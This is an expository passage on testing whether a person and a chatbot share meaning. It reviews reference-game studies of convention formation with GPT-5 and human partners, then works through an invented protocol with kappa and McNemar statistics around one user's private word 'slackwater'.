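Disagreement can be even better evidence. Suppose the woman is angry with her sister over a loan and calls the silence between them "slackwater". She has said the word applies only when both people know that something is over, but her sister still expects the money. A model that only mirrors her will probably agree, while one that has grasped the word might point out that her sister doesn't know yet. The friend should also try a version in which the sister does know, since a model that objects to both may just be contrary.

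## Naming abstract figures together

A model that copies the woman's words still has to match them to the right things. Psychologists study this with reference games, in which one partner describes an item and the other must pick it out. Each turn has a right answer, which is not true of a conversation about a marriage. The items are often tangrams, abstract figures built from triangles and other simple shapes. A figure that looks like an ice skater to one person may look like a kneeling monk to another, so the players have to agree on what to call it.

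### Why a short name that works is evidence

Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published the classic version of this task in 1986. A director describes a set of figures one by one, and a matcher tries to put an identical set in the same order. The two then repeat the task with the same figures in new orders. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used the same task with pictures of unusual baskets. One of their human pairs tried several descriptions of one basket in the first two rounds and settled on "scary rodent" by the third.

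In 1996 Susan Brennan and Clark called such an agreement a conceptual pact. Two partners agree, for the time being, to see an item in a particular way. A convention, by contrast, is a meaning that a whole language community knows. (Some of the studies below use "convention" for both.)

When partners have a pact, their descriptions get shorter, keep the same words and still lead to the right item. Each of these signs could have another cause if it appeared alone. A bored director also writes less, but then the matcher makes more mistakes. A director who repeats the same long description also keeps the same words, but the description may be detailed enough for any stranger to follow. If the matcher keeps finding a figure from two words that other people would not use for it, the partners must be relying on earlier rounds for the rest of the meaning. One of Zeng and colleagues' pairs called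 a basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which would be useless to anyone who had not played with them.

Other research ties these names to the pair that uses them. Hawkins and colleagues found in 2020 that the meanings of descriptions become stable within a pair but diverge between pairs. In 1989 Michael Schober and Clark found that matchers did better than people who only overheard the same conversation, because matchers could ask questions. Poelitz and colleagues note that people may even keep an agreed name when a more efficient one is available.

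The game tests whether two partners apply a name to the same figure, which is only part of shared content. They have already discussed that figure, and nobody asks them what the name implies. A tester could add a last round in which each partner separately decides which new figures also count as a "scary rodent".

### People and GPT-5 as partners

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5. The 109 people in the first experiment did not know whether their partner was human. Each pair played 50 turns with the same ten tangrams, and each tangram came up once in every block of ten turns. The partners took turns as director and matcher. The director typed one description, the matcher picked a figure without replying, and both then saw the target and the matcher's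 choice. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the people, plus a note on how to format its answers.

Jones and colleagues also measured the word overlap between each description and the pair's previous description of the same figure. Word overlap is the share of distinct words in the two descriptions that appear in both.

| Pair | Right picks, first to last block | Words per message, first to last block | Word overlap |
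|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 rising to 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | Between the other two, ending at about 30 | 0.23 rising to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, ending at about twice the human figure |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so every kind of pair did much better than chance from the start. But the mixed pairs were less accurate at the end than the human pairs were at the beginning.

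The AI pairs improved from 56% to 86% by the second block. If two copies of GPT-5 just described and saw everything alike, they should have done well at once, so the improvement is good evidence that they used their earlier turns. It is less clear how they used them. A matcher that meets the same long description again could look up which figure was right last time without examining the figure, so a correct match may not show that the pair share a way of seeing it. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, shuffled the images in their own games to keep a listening model from taking this shortcut.

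People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. A smaller model classified 68% of the human pairs' descriptions as analogies, such as "the ice skater", but only 5% of the AI pairs' descriptions. It classified the rest of the AI pairs' descriptions as lists of shapes or a mix of the two approaches. In mixed games, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

Overlap is low in mixed pairs partly because the partners' messages differ in length. If a person uses 8 different words and GPT-5 uses 40, their overlap cannot exceed 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2, even if GPT-5 repeats every word the person wrote. The second experiment removed most of this problem by making the messages similar in length.

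### Telling the model to write like a person

For that experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. They tested the prompt in games between copies of the model and adjusted it until the descriptions resembled people's. A description might start as a "leaping dancer" with notes on the figure's head, arm and leg, and end as just "leaping dancer". Of 142 participants, 64 played with each other, 39 with GPT-5 under the new prompt and 39 under the old one.

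The new prompt made the mixed pairs' messages about as short as the human pairs' and slightly improved accuracy (p = 0.04). But the mixed pairs still picked the right figure much less often than the human pairs and reused fewer words. When two copies of GPT-5 both had the new prompt, their messages were short, and they reached very high accuracy and word overlap. Long messages therefore cannot be the main reason that mixed pairs fail.

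Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. Two people would have this in common, as would two copies of one model. The explanation fits the results, but the prompt may also have made it harder for people and GPT-5 to work together. It included an instruction to shorten descriptions as the game went on, whereas a considerate person waits until the partner has understood before shortening them. Another copy of GPT-5 can consult the full early description in its history, but a person has to remember it.

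Under the humanlike prompt, GPT-5 kept more of a description's wording when the last one had worked. This counts somewhat against the second explanation, because it shows that the model took past success into account when shortening. A more direct check would be to show the model's short names to people and fresh copies of GPT-5 who haven't yet played the game. If the fresh copies can find the "leaping dancer" and the people can't, the problem is that the model and people see the figures differently. If both do equally badly, the model is probably dropping details too early.

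### What players thought of their partners

After the game, people rated how helpful their partner had been and how much the partner had taken their perspective, used their shared history and adapted to them. In the second experiment, human partners scored highest on all four questions, GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt came next, and GPT-5 with the old prompt came last. Accuracy followed the same order. These ratings are close to a measure of felt understanding, which in this game was related to how well the partners were doing.

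Zeng and colleagues asked people more directly how well their partner had understood, on a scale from 1 to 5. People gave human partners about 4.6 and GPT-5.2 an average of 2.6 as the matcher and 3.2 as the director.

Users of the emotional-support agent PAIR never saw the model's errors, and their ratings were almost unrelated to those errors. Jones and colleagues' players saw the result of every pick. A player who has just watched a partner choose the wrong figure three times in ten can tell from the results that they were misunderstood. An experimenter could hide the results from half the pairs. If those players' ratings still followed accuracy, people would seem able to sense misunderstanding from the messages alone.

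Suspicion that the partner was an AI may also have lowered the ratings. In the first experiment, 83% of the people who played with GPT-5 thought it was an AI, and the Fast Friends studies found that an AI label alone makes people feel less close to a partner. But 59% of those who played with humanlike GPT-5 took it for a person, and the whole group who played with it still rated it below human partners on average.

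The ratings suggest that players noticed their partner was bad at the game, but apparently concluded that it was a person who played badly. This is evidence against Jones and colleagues' worry that people may not notice a model's failings, since so many mistook it for a human. However, the rankings only compare group averages, so they don't show whether the players within a group who felt best understood also had the best scores.

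### Pairs who never spoke

Two copies of GPT-5 could use the same words without ever having interacted, so the AI pairs' high word overlap does not by itself show that they formed a pact. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this using pseudo-pairs as a control, matching turns from players who did the same task but never spoke to each other.

They started from the transcripts of 42 human pairs who had played a spoken tangram game, and had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a text version. Both partners see a board of 20 coloured pieces, and one of them also sees which piece is the target. That player describes it, and the other may ask questions before guessing. After a right guess they swap roles and start a new round. Wang and colleagues then built the pseudo-pairs as follows:

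1. Take a round from one pair, such as pair A's third round, in which the target is the figure they call the skater.
2. Search another pair's session for a round about the same figure at nearly the same point. The two rounds may never be more than two places apart.
3. Among those, look for a round with a similar number of turns and the same outcome. If there is none, relax these two conditions.
4. Join the two rounds into one round of an invented pair, and don't use either again.
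5. Repeat this for the rest of pair A's rounds, then measure shared wording as in a real pair.

Both sides of a pseudo-pair have about the same experience with the figure, but they did not gain it together. An invented example shows what the comparison can reveal, using the word-overlap measure from above and leaving out words like "the" and "with".

| Pair | First description | Later description | Shared ÷ total | Overlap |
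|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, real | ice, skater, raised, arms | skater | 1 ÷ 4 | 0.25 |
| Two people, pseudo | ice, skater, raised, arms | monk | 0 ÷ 5 | 0 |
| Two AI copies, real | diamond, head, large, triangle, small, feet | diamond, head, large, triangle, small, feet, pointing, left | 6 ÷ 8 | 0.75 |
| Two AI copies, pseudo | diamond, head, large, triangle, small, feet | diamond, head, large, triangle, small, feet, tilted, body | 6 ÷ 8 | 0.75 |

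The real AI pair's wording overlaps three times as much as the real human pair's. Without a shared history, the human overlap disappears but the AI overlap is just as high, so only the human pair's wording is evidence of a pact.

Wang and colleagues used a coarser measure. A program found expressions that both partners had used, grouped near-equivalents such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape", and calculated the share of turns containing at least one of them. In real human pairs, about 20% of turns did. The odds were 6.85 times as high as in human pseudo-pairs, which implies a rate of about 3.5% in the pseudo-pairs. For AI, the average was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-pairs.

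The human figure of 6.85 probably overstates the effect of shared history. A turn counts if it contains any of the pair's shared expressions, and more of these can accumulate in a longer session. Real human pairs played 78 rounds on average, but human pseudo-pairs had only about 10. A fairer comparison would cut the real sessions to ten rounds. Some of the difference is surely due to shared history, since a label like "the batman" is hard to explain by the task alone.

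### A score with no room to rise

GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and almost any description that long will contain something the partner has also written. Since the pseudo-pairs already scored 0.982 out of a maximum of 1, a shared history could hardly have raised the score. High overlap between copies of GPT-5 is therefore no evidence that they formed a pact, but it doesn't rule one out.

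Wang and colleagues found a hint of a small effect with a different measure, the amount of shared material in each round. Real AI pairs had modestly more of it than pseudo-pairs in the middle of the session.

Testing how the history affects accuracy would be more informative than judging how the messages sound. An experimenter could let two copies of GPT-5 play several rounds, then replace the matcher's history with one from another AI pair. A drop in accuracy would mean the matcher had been relying on something particular to its partner, even if the wording looked ordinary. The early jump in Jones and colleagues' AI pairs suggests that accuracy might drop, so their results may be compatible with those of Wang and colleagues.

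Nothing in Wang and colleagues' game encouraged the models to be brief. Long descriptions tire people but not GPT-5. When a piece came up for the second time, people's descriptions dropped from 29 words to 15, while GPT-5's went from 72 to 69. Wang and colleagues argue that this lack of tiredness explains why GPT-5's descriptions stay long but not why real and pseudo-pairs look alike. However, it may explain both, because long descriptions push both scores to the ceiling on this measure. Limiting every description to five words would force the copies of GPT-5 to choose what to mention. If real partners had a pact, they could then make the same choices more often than strangers.

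Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-5 failed more often late in a session, which they connect with its poor use of accumulated history. The failures probably have a simpler explanation. Each piece carried a two-letter tag that players were not allowed to mention in their messages, and the software ended a session as soon as a player did. All 45 sessions ended this way, and exactly 45 of the 905 rounds failed. The failed rounds were therefore probably the ones in which a player mentioned a tag, and each would have been the last round of its session.

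The study's AI pairs were all copies of one model, and no person was paired with an AI. The study therefore does not show whether a person and a chatbot can form a pact, but it gives testers a way to check a claim that they have.

### Scoring actions instead of words

Poelitz and colleagues also distrust repeated wording as a sign of common ground, but they cite Jones and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues as showing that people and AI can converge on the same expressions. This overstates how much the human-AI pairs converged. The overlap in their wording rose by only 0.07 in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, and in Zeng and colleagues' games it stayed low with a human director and fell with an AI director.

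Poelitz and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark scores joint action instead. A person and GPT-4.1 solve a puzzle together, which requires them to refer to pieces, keep track of what they have done and repair mistakes. The researchers also vary how aware the partners are of the state of the task. Earlier studies found that people confirm and clarify more when they can see less of a partner's work, so a tester can check whether the same happens with an AI partner. According to the abstract, the benchmark reproduced established findings about people working together and revealed clear differences when one partner was an AI.

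This adds a useful check, because a partner who says "got it" and then moves the wrong piece has not understood. But a correct move doesn't prove a pact. A partner with no shared history would make the same move if the instruction were clear enough, so the benchmark would still need a fresh copy of the model for comparison.

### Two results for AI pairs

Jones and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5 copies improved until they were almost perfect, but Zeng and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5.2 copies got worse. The two games differed in several ways, including how much reasoning the model could write for itself before answering.

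| | Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets, with extra ones in the matcher's set |
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Roles | Partners alternate | Same director throughout |
| Conversation | One description per turn | Free chat |
| Feedback | After every pick | After each round of 12 |
| Accuracy of AI pairs | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

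In Zeng and colleagues' game, the director had to describe the baskets in a grid in order. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes lost track of its position and described the wrong basket, including ones that the matcher had already placed. This is a serious mistake, but it is a failure to keep track of the task, and the two partners may still agree on what each basket is called. Jones and colleagues marked a single target each time, so their directors did not have to keep track of a position.

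The reasoning setting may also affect accuracy. Zeng and colleagues tried low, medium and high reasoning with AI pairs, and accuracy in the fourth round was 92%, 92% and 100%, compared with 77% in the main experiment, which ran the model without reasoning. They see no evidence of common ground here because accuracy did not rise steadily. But these pairs scored between 92% and 100% in the first round, so they had little room to improve. With at most two games per setting, the results are only tentative evidence that the decline in the main experiment came largely from the lack of reasoning.

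In both studies, AI pairs kept writing long descriptions, and mixed human-AI pairs did worse than human pairs. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round, partly because of the misplaced descriptions. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other condition and did not improve, although these pairs exchanged more words and turns than the others.

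The newest models in any of these experiments are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all available by the start of 2026. Zeng and colleagues tested Gemini and Claude only as partners for GPT-5.2, again in at most two games per pairing. Both pairings with Gemini ended at 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell from 25% to 8% when Claude was the matcher and rose from 33% to 63% when Claude was the director. Different models did worse together than copies of one model, as Jones and colleagues' explanation would predict. However, skipping one basket can put all the later ones in the wrong position, so scores this low may be weak evidence about naming. Neither Gemini nor Claude played with people, so we can't infer from these games how a newer chatbot would do with a human partner.

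### Training a model to use short names

Vaduguru and colleagues showed that training can change how a model names things. They had one model describe an image and another try to pick that image out of four. The first model wrote four descriptions of each image, and the researchers trained it to prefer the shortest one that led to a correct guess over any that were longer or had failed.

They then had the trained model describe images to people over 20 turns, with four images that each came up repeatedly. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter during the game while success rose by 27%. With photographs, they became 41% shorter and success rose by 16%. The wording also grew more stable, and people responded faster than they did to models without this training. Training for success alone produced accurate messages, but they grew 7% longer. When the model was trained only for brevity,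 a simulated listener guessed at close to chance in the photograph games.

This is the best evidence that a person and a language model can arrive at short names that work, and it means that the failures in the other studies are not inevitable. But the model always described the figures and the person always picked, so only the people had to learn new names. The study didn't test whether a model can learn a person's names, which is what matters for the woman with "slackwater".

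The study also gives some support to Jones and colleagues' explanation. Before the tangram training, Vaduguru and colleagues used people's descriptions of tangrams to adjust the part of the model that processes images, so the model had already learned something about how people see these figures when it began to shorten its names.

With only four images on the screen, a short name may also work for someone who has never played. For example, a newcomer could pick out the "leaping dancer" if the other three figures are sitting down. A tester could show the last messages of each game to new people and have them identify the figures. The names would be partner-specific to the extent that the original listeners did better than the newcomers.

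Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used a game with words in place of pictures. The speaker has to describe an everyday object, such as a dustpan, without naming it. The researchers trained models on television scripts, in which characters often refer to something more briefly the second time. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% during the game.

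Hua and colleagues also had people play 200 games as speakers with GPT-4o as the listener, without telling them that it was a model. They removed the 35.5% of participants whose wording was least consistent, because some had thought they were supposed to vary it. In the remaining games, people's messages became shorter and more consistent, and GPT-4o picked the right object more often, so a person and a model can do well together when the person does the naming and the objects are familiar. The consistency result is weak because the least consistent speakers had been removed, but the shorter messages and better picks are more convincing. Vaduguru and colleagues likewise found that some human speakers keep giving long and varied descriptions, so a tester should not treat every human pair as a good example of mutual understanding.

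### Labels that start with no meaning

Names like "skater" and "dancer" already mean something to both partners, so Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) used only the labels A, B and C in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*. People and a computer agent sorted ten circles into up to three groups. The person saw each circle's size, brightness and notch angle, but no colour. The agent received numbers for brightness and colour, but not size or angle. Neither had enough information to sort the circles well alone.

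The partners took turns proposing a label for a circle, and the other accepted or rejected it. The agent decided with a rule from statistics called Metropolis-Hastings:

**chance of accepting** = min(1, *P*(*c* | new label) ÷ *P*(*c* | current label))

Here *c* is the group the agent has privately put the circle in, and each *P* is the probability the agent gives that group for a circle with the given label. Suppose the agent considers the group 60% likely under the current label, A, and 30% likely under the proposed label, B. It then accepts B with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. If it considered the group more likely under B than under A, it would always accept B.

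Other participants played with an agent that accepted or rejected everything they proposed. After 200 turns, the researchers compared each partner's labels with those a statistical model produced from both partners' information. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Agent's rule | People in the group | Agent's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs each proposal | 26 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
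| Always accepts | 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Always rejects | 23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The agent scored much higher when it took in the person's labels than when it rejected them. People's own scores differed less between the groups, and those differences were not statistically significant. The labels also carried information that the agent could not see. Since "A" meant nothing in particular at the start, its final use must have come from the game, which makes it stronger evidence of a partner-specific meaning than a familiar word would be.

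But the agent that weighed each proposal did not do significantly better than the one that accepted them all. So an agent can largely come to share a person's labels just by adopting whatever the person proposes. Okumura and colleagues' agent was also a small statistical program that grouped numbers and had no language. The experiment shows that people can build shared labels with a machine, but not whether they do so with a chatbot.

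A tester could still borrow the idea of using labels with no prior meaning. If the woman and her chatbot had spent their evenings working out how to use an invented word, such as "tarvic", instead of a sailors' term, a fresh copy of the chatbot would have almost no basis for guessing what it meant. But the test cases would have to be new, because a chatbot that had accepted every label she proposed could repeat those labels for the old cases.

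## One protocol built from these tests, with a worked example

Each experiment so far removed only one way in which two parties can seem to understand each other when they don't, so a tester checking a particular pair has to combine several designs. In the table, the five claims keep their earlier numbers: (1) felt understanding, (2) sameness of meaning, (3) its origin in the exchange, (4) a joint product and (5) the model's own experience.

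| Design | What stays the same | Rival explanation it removes | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free replies, as in Garfinkel's counselling experiment | The setting and the person's expectations | The person would find understanding in any reply | Whether claim 1 is evidence for claim 2 |
| One text under two labels, as in Kleinert and colleagues | The text | The feeling depends on who the person thinks wrote it | Claim 1 |
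| Feeling and accuracy measured together, as in Quan and colleagues | The conversation | People feel understood however inaccurate the partner is | Whether claim 1 is evidence for claim 2 |
| Withheld information, as in Saloviita and colleagues | The partners and the task | The partner who knew the answer supplied it | Claim 2 |
| Reversing the user's opinion | The facts the model has | The model agrees with whatever the user believes | Whether the model's own statements are evidence for claims 2 or 5 |
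| Repeated naming, as in Jones and colleagues | The partners and the items | The partners use one name for different things | Claim 2 |
| Pseudo-pairs, as in Wang, Mishra and colleagues | The task and each side's experience of it | The task or the training produced the shared words | Claim 3 |
| Overhearers, as in Schober and Clark | The words of the conversation | Anyone could have picked up the meaning by listening | Claim 3 |

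None of these designs tests claim 4, which needs a comparison of its own, or claim 5, for which there is no agreed test.

### Sorting forty new cases

In the worked example, the woman claims that she and the persona her chatbot has taken on share the meaning of "slackwater". She first has to put a number on the claim, and she says that they will agree on at least 85% of new cases, or seventeen in twenty. Her friend then extends the test with the sealed list as follows:

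1. The friend, who has not read the conversations, writes about sixty short situations.
2. The woman drops any that she and the model have discussed. She sorts the rest alone, keeps the first twenty that are slackwater and the first twenty that are not, and seals her answers.
3. The friend shuffles the forty cases and gives them to copies of the model that have the pair's history, along with a few cases that the woman did explain to it.
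4. The friend gives the forty cases to copies with another user's history of equal length, copies with no history, and copies with only the woman's one-sentence definition.
5. A stranger who has read the whole transcript sorts the cases too.
6. A week later, the woman sorts them again without looking at her first answers.

Keeping twenty cases of each kind makes the chance level easy to calculate. A model that always answers yes will match her on half the cases, and a model that answers at random will do the same on average.

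The protocol includes the other user's history because any long text can change a model's replies. This history should come from someone who also talked about the end of a marriage, has given permission, and never used the word "slackwater". If the other user hadn't talked about a marriage, the woman's copies might do better just because they have more text about marriages to draw on.

Since a model's answers are partly random, the friend should put each case to five separate copies of each kind and take the majority answer. This makes the answers steadier, but the number of cases is still forty.

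These are the invented results:

| Who sorted the cases | Matches with her sealed list | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, a week later | 36 of 40 | 0.80 |
| Model with the pair's history | 30 of 40 | 0.50 |
| Stranger who read the transcript | 29 of 40 | 0.45 |
| Model with only her definition | 28 of 40 | 0.40 |
| Model with another user's history | 27 of 40 | 0.35 |
| Model with no history | 26 of 40 | 0.30 |

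Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

**κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)**

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The model with the pair's history matched her on 30 of 40 cases, or 75%, so its kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The same 75% would be much less impressive if each of them said yes to 80% of the cases. Chance agreement would then be 68%, and kappa would be 0.07 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.22. A tester should therefore report the matches and the chance level as well as kappa. Labels such as "moderate", which some textbooks give to a kappa of 0.50, are only rules of thumb, and comparing the rows of the table is more useful here.

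The model with the pair's history did better than chance, since tossing a coin for each case would produce 30 or more matches only about once in 900 attempts. The model with no history probably did too, since a coin would produce 26 or more matches only 4% of the time. It could have guessed from the sailors' term and from general knowledge of how people behave when something is ending. Beating chance is therefore weak evidence that the woman and her chatbot worked out a meaning together.

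Her claim of 85% narrowly passes the test. If their true rate of agreement were 85%, they would get 30 or fewer matches about 7% of the time and 29 or fewer about 3% of the time. A rule that rejects the claim at 29 or fewer matches therefore doesn't reject it here, because they got 30. When she sorted the cases a second time, she agreed with her first sorting on 36 of them, so 85% was a reasonable claim. If she had agreed with herself on only 30, we could hardly expect the model to do better.

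### Did their own history make the difference?

The model got 30 matches with the pair's history and 27 with the other user's. To tell whether a difference of three cases is enough to conclude anything, the friend has to compare the two versions case by case.

| | Other user's history: match | Other user's history: no match |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair's history: match** | 24 | 6 |
| **Pair's history: no match** | 3 | 7 |

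In 31 cases both versions matched her or both failed to, so those cases can't favour either history. McNemar's test uses only the other nine, of which six favour the pair's history and three the other user's. If the two histories were equally useful, each of these nine cases would be like a coin toss. The exact *p*-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

***p* = 2 × (84 + 36 + 9 + 1) ÷ 2⁹ = 260 ÷ 512 ≈ 0.51**

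The numbers in brackets are the ways of getting six, seven, eight or nine heads in nine tosses. Even if the pair's history made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3, in either direction, would occur about half the time.

The test is therefore inconclusive, and it doesn't show that the history had no effect. A rough 95% interval for the history's effect on agreement runs from 7 percentage points worse to 22 points better. With nine deciding cases, only a split of 8 to 1 or 9 to 0 would bring *p* below 0.05. Even if the woman is right and a deciding case is twice as likely to favour the pair's history, nine such cases would split that unevenly only about one time in seven, so a test of this size would probably not detect the effect.

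With 400 cases in the same proportions, 60 would favour the pair's history and 30 the other user's, and *p* would be about 0.002. That would be good evidence that the pair's history helped, but not that it helped a lot, because the model would match her on 75% of cases with the pair's history and 67.5% with the other user's. The larger test could also count against her report. If the 90 deciding cases split evenly, the interval would extend about 5 points either side of zero, which would make a large benefit from the pair's history unlikely.

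Researchers normally work out such numbers before they start. Kleinert and colleagues calculated that each of their studies of closeness needed 318 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected.

Few people would sort 400 cases of slackwater, and someone who did might find her sense of the word drifting. The friend could instead recruit ten users with private terms and give each of them forty cases, though the result would then be about users like her rather than about her in particular. One unusually good pair could also supply most of the 60 favourable cases, so the friend should also count how many pairs did better with their own history. If nine of the ten did, *p* would be about 0.02.

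The friend could also pick harder cases. Before unsealing anything, the friend gives a large pool of situations to copies that have only the definition, and keeps those on which the copies disagree. The definition doesn't settle these cases, so any effect of the evenings of talk is more likely to show. The rate of agreement will be lower than in everyday use, so it would be unfair to hold her to 85% on them.

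### The stranger who read the transcript

In the invented results, the stranger did almost as well as the model with the pair's history. With people, we would expect a bigger gap, because an overhearer can't ask questions.

*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures from Schober and Clark's experiment. Partners who could talk to the speaker matched the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round got between 68% and 73%, even when they could stop and restart the recording. The stranger in the woman's case should therefore read from the first evening on, because reading only the last few evenings would put the stranger at a disadvantage.

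The chatbot took part in the conversation, but when it sorts the cases it has only the text to go on, much like the stranger. If the stranger does as well, then the meaning is real but public, since anyone who reads the transcript can learn it. Claim 2 would hold to the extent that the scores are high, and claim 3 could hold too, because the stranger learned the word from the pair's exchange. She would have to give up the idea that the understanding exists only between the two of them. That may not bother her, since a meaning can still belong to the pair after other people learn it.

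If the model clearly beats the stranger, there are at least two possible reasons. The model may have asked about the points it found unclear, so the transcript contains the answers it needed but not necessarily the ones the stranger needed. Or the stranger, a volunteer, may have been tired by the fourth evening of conversation about the divorce. The friend can check this by giving the same transcript to another company's model. If that model does as well as the woman's chatbot, careful reading is probably enough to explain the result.

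But a model should not replace the human stranger altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues had seven models read transcripts in which pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets. The students had made no mistakes, but the best average accuracy for any model was 76.5%, and reading more rounds by the same pair did not reliably help. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and the task depended on recognising pictures. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well a current model would read a conversation about a marriage, but it is a reason to use both human and model readers.

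### Reversing the roles

So far only the model has had to show that it understands. "We understood each other" also implies that the woman understands the model.

She could predict the model's answer to each of the forty cases. If she assumes that every answer will match hers, she will be right 30 times without knowing anything about the model. To show that she understands it, she has to predict which ten answers will differ from hers. Suppose she marks ten cases as likely to differ, and six of them are real disagreements. Guessing would find 2.5 on average, and would find six or more less than 1% of the time. She would then understand her chatbot rather well, including where its meanings differ from hers.

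A stricter version starts from a term the model introduced. In their puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues sorted noun phrases by whether only the person, only the AI, or both had used them. The friend could sort the phrases in the transcript the same way and choose one that the model used first and the woman later adopted, such as "lamp-keeping". The woman and the model then swap roles, so the model's answers are the sealed list and the woman sorts the cases.

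The model may not have a settled meaning for her to grasp. To check, the friend should put each case to ten copies of the model, each given the pair's history, and keep only the cases on which at least nine agree. If the copies rarely agree, the model applies "lamp-keeping" more or less at random, and the woman cannot share its meaning. If they usually agree, the friend can compare her score with that of someone who has seen only the phrase.

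### Picking the partner's reply from four

Some users feel they would recognize their chatbot's replies anywhere. To test this, the woman writes twenty new messages like those she normally sends. The friend collects four replies to each, one from a copy with her history and three from copies with other users' histories, then removes names, private words and symbols and trims the replies to a similar length. The woman has to pick her partner's reply from each set of four.

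If she guessed, she would get five right on average, eight or more about 10% of the time, and nine or more about 4% of the time. Nine is therefore a sensible pass mark.

Suppose she gets fourteen, which would happen by luck only about three times in 100,000 attempts. Something in her history evidently makes the replies recognisable, but she may be recognising only their style. Her chatbot has picked up some of her phrases and rhythms, and the persona has habits of its own. She might recognise both even in a reply about something impersonal, such as blocked drains.

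Similar style also did not ensure shared content when Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to write like a person. Its descriptions came to resemble people's, but human-model pairs still did worse than human pairs.

A study of facilitated communication illustrates the same gap. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* reports that the typed messages show stylistic imprints from both the disabled person and the facilitator. This is some evidence that the disabled person was not entirely passive. However, the researchers say their methods cannot separate the two contributions sentence by sentence, so the result does not establish who decided what to say.

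The friend can separate style from content by having another program rewrite all four replies in the same flat prose. If the woman's score then drops from fourteen to six, she had mostly been recognising the style, since she would get six or more 38% of the time by guessing. If she still gets fourteen, she is recognising something in the content, but it might be details about her sister or her job. The sorting test is therefore still better for checking whether she and the model share the meaning of "slackwater".

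### Comparing joint work with separate work

For claim 4, the woman has to name a product and a quality. Suppose she says that she and her chatbot write better short poems about loss than either would alone. The friend writes forty briefs, such as "four lines for a neighbour whose dog has died", and shuffles them. The woman writes poems for twenty briefs alone and for the other twenty with her chatbot, spending the same time on each poem. A fresh copy of the model, without her history, also writes a poem for every brief. Judges then see both poems for each brief, unlabelled, and choose the better one.

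| Poem compared with the model's own | Judges preferred it |
|---|---|
| Written together | 15 of 20 |
| Written by the woman alone | 7 of 20 |

In these invented results, the joint poems beat the model's poems (*p* ≈ 0.04), and did so more often than the woman's solo poems did (*p* ≈ 0.025 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples). That would support the claim that the pair writes better than either party alone. To attribute the improvement to this particular partnership, the friend would also need poems that the woman wrote with a fresh copy of the model.

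While building their emotional-support agent, Quan and colleagues used blind comparisons of this kind to choose between four sets of instructions for the model. Three trained raters made 1,080 comparisons between unlabelled outputs for 30 scenarios. All the outputs came from one model, so their style was unlikely to reveal much about which instructions had produced them. The woman's judges, however, may well recognise a chatbot's poem and mark it up or down for that reason. The friend should ask them to guess who wrote each poem, and treat the result with caution if they usually guess right.

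Choosing among drafts can also make the joint poems better. If the woman reads ten drafts from her chatbot and keeps the best, the model working alone should also write ten, and somebody else should choose among them. If the joint poems are then no longer better, she mostly contributed by choosing well. That is a real contribution, but people who say that something arose between them and a chatbot usually mean more than this.

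Claim 4 is partly about novelty, and a better poem is not necessarily a new one. To test for novelty, the friend can note the central image of each joint poem and have fresh copies of the model write fifty poems from the same brief. If the image turns up among them, the model could have produced it alone. The phrase lists borrowed from Poelitz and colleagues can help trace who introduced an image, though a phrase that both partners used may have come entirely from one of them.

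### Rules written before the results

The woman and her friend should write down what each result will mean before they unseal anything. Jones and colleagues did something similar for their naming game. They registered their questions in advance and stated which pairs should do better under each rival theory.

Kleinert and colleagues had registered a prediction that students would feel closer to human partners than to the AI, especially after deep talk. The published result was the opposite, which readers can see because the prediction was on record.

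For the woman, the rules might be these:

| Result | Agreed conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model fails on cases she did explain to it | The test is void until the friend has restored the history and written new cases |
| 29 or fewer matches with the pair's history | Her claim of 85% agreement has failed |
| 26 or more matches with the pair's history | The model can apply the word better than by guessing |
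| The pair's history beats the other user's, with *p* below 0.05 | Something in their exchange helped |
| The pair's history beats the other user's, but a copy with only her definition does about as well | One sentence of the exchange may explain the benefit |
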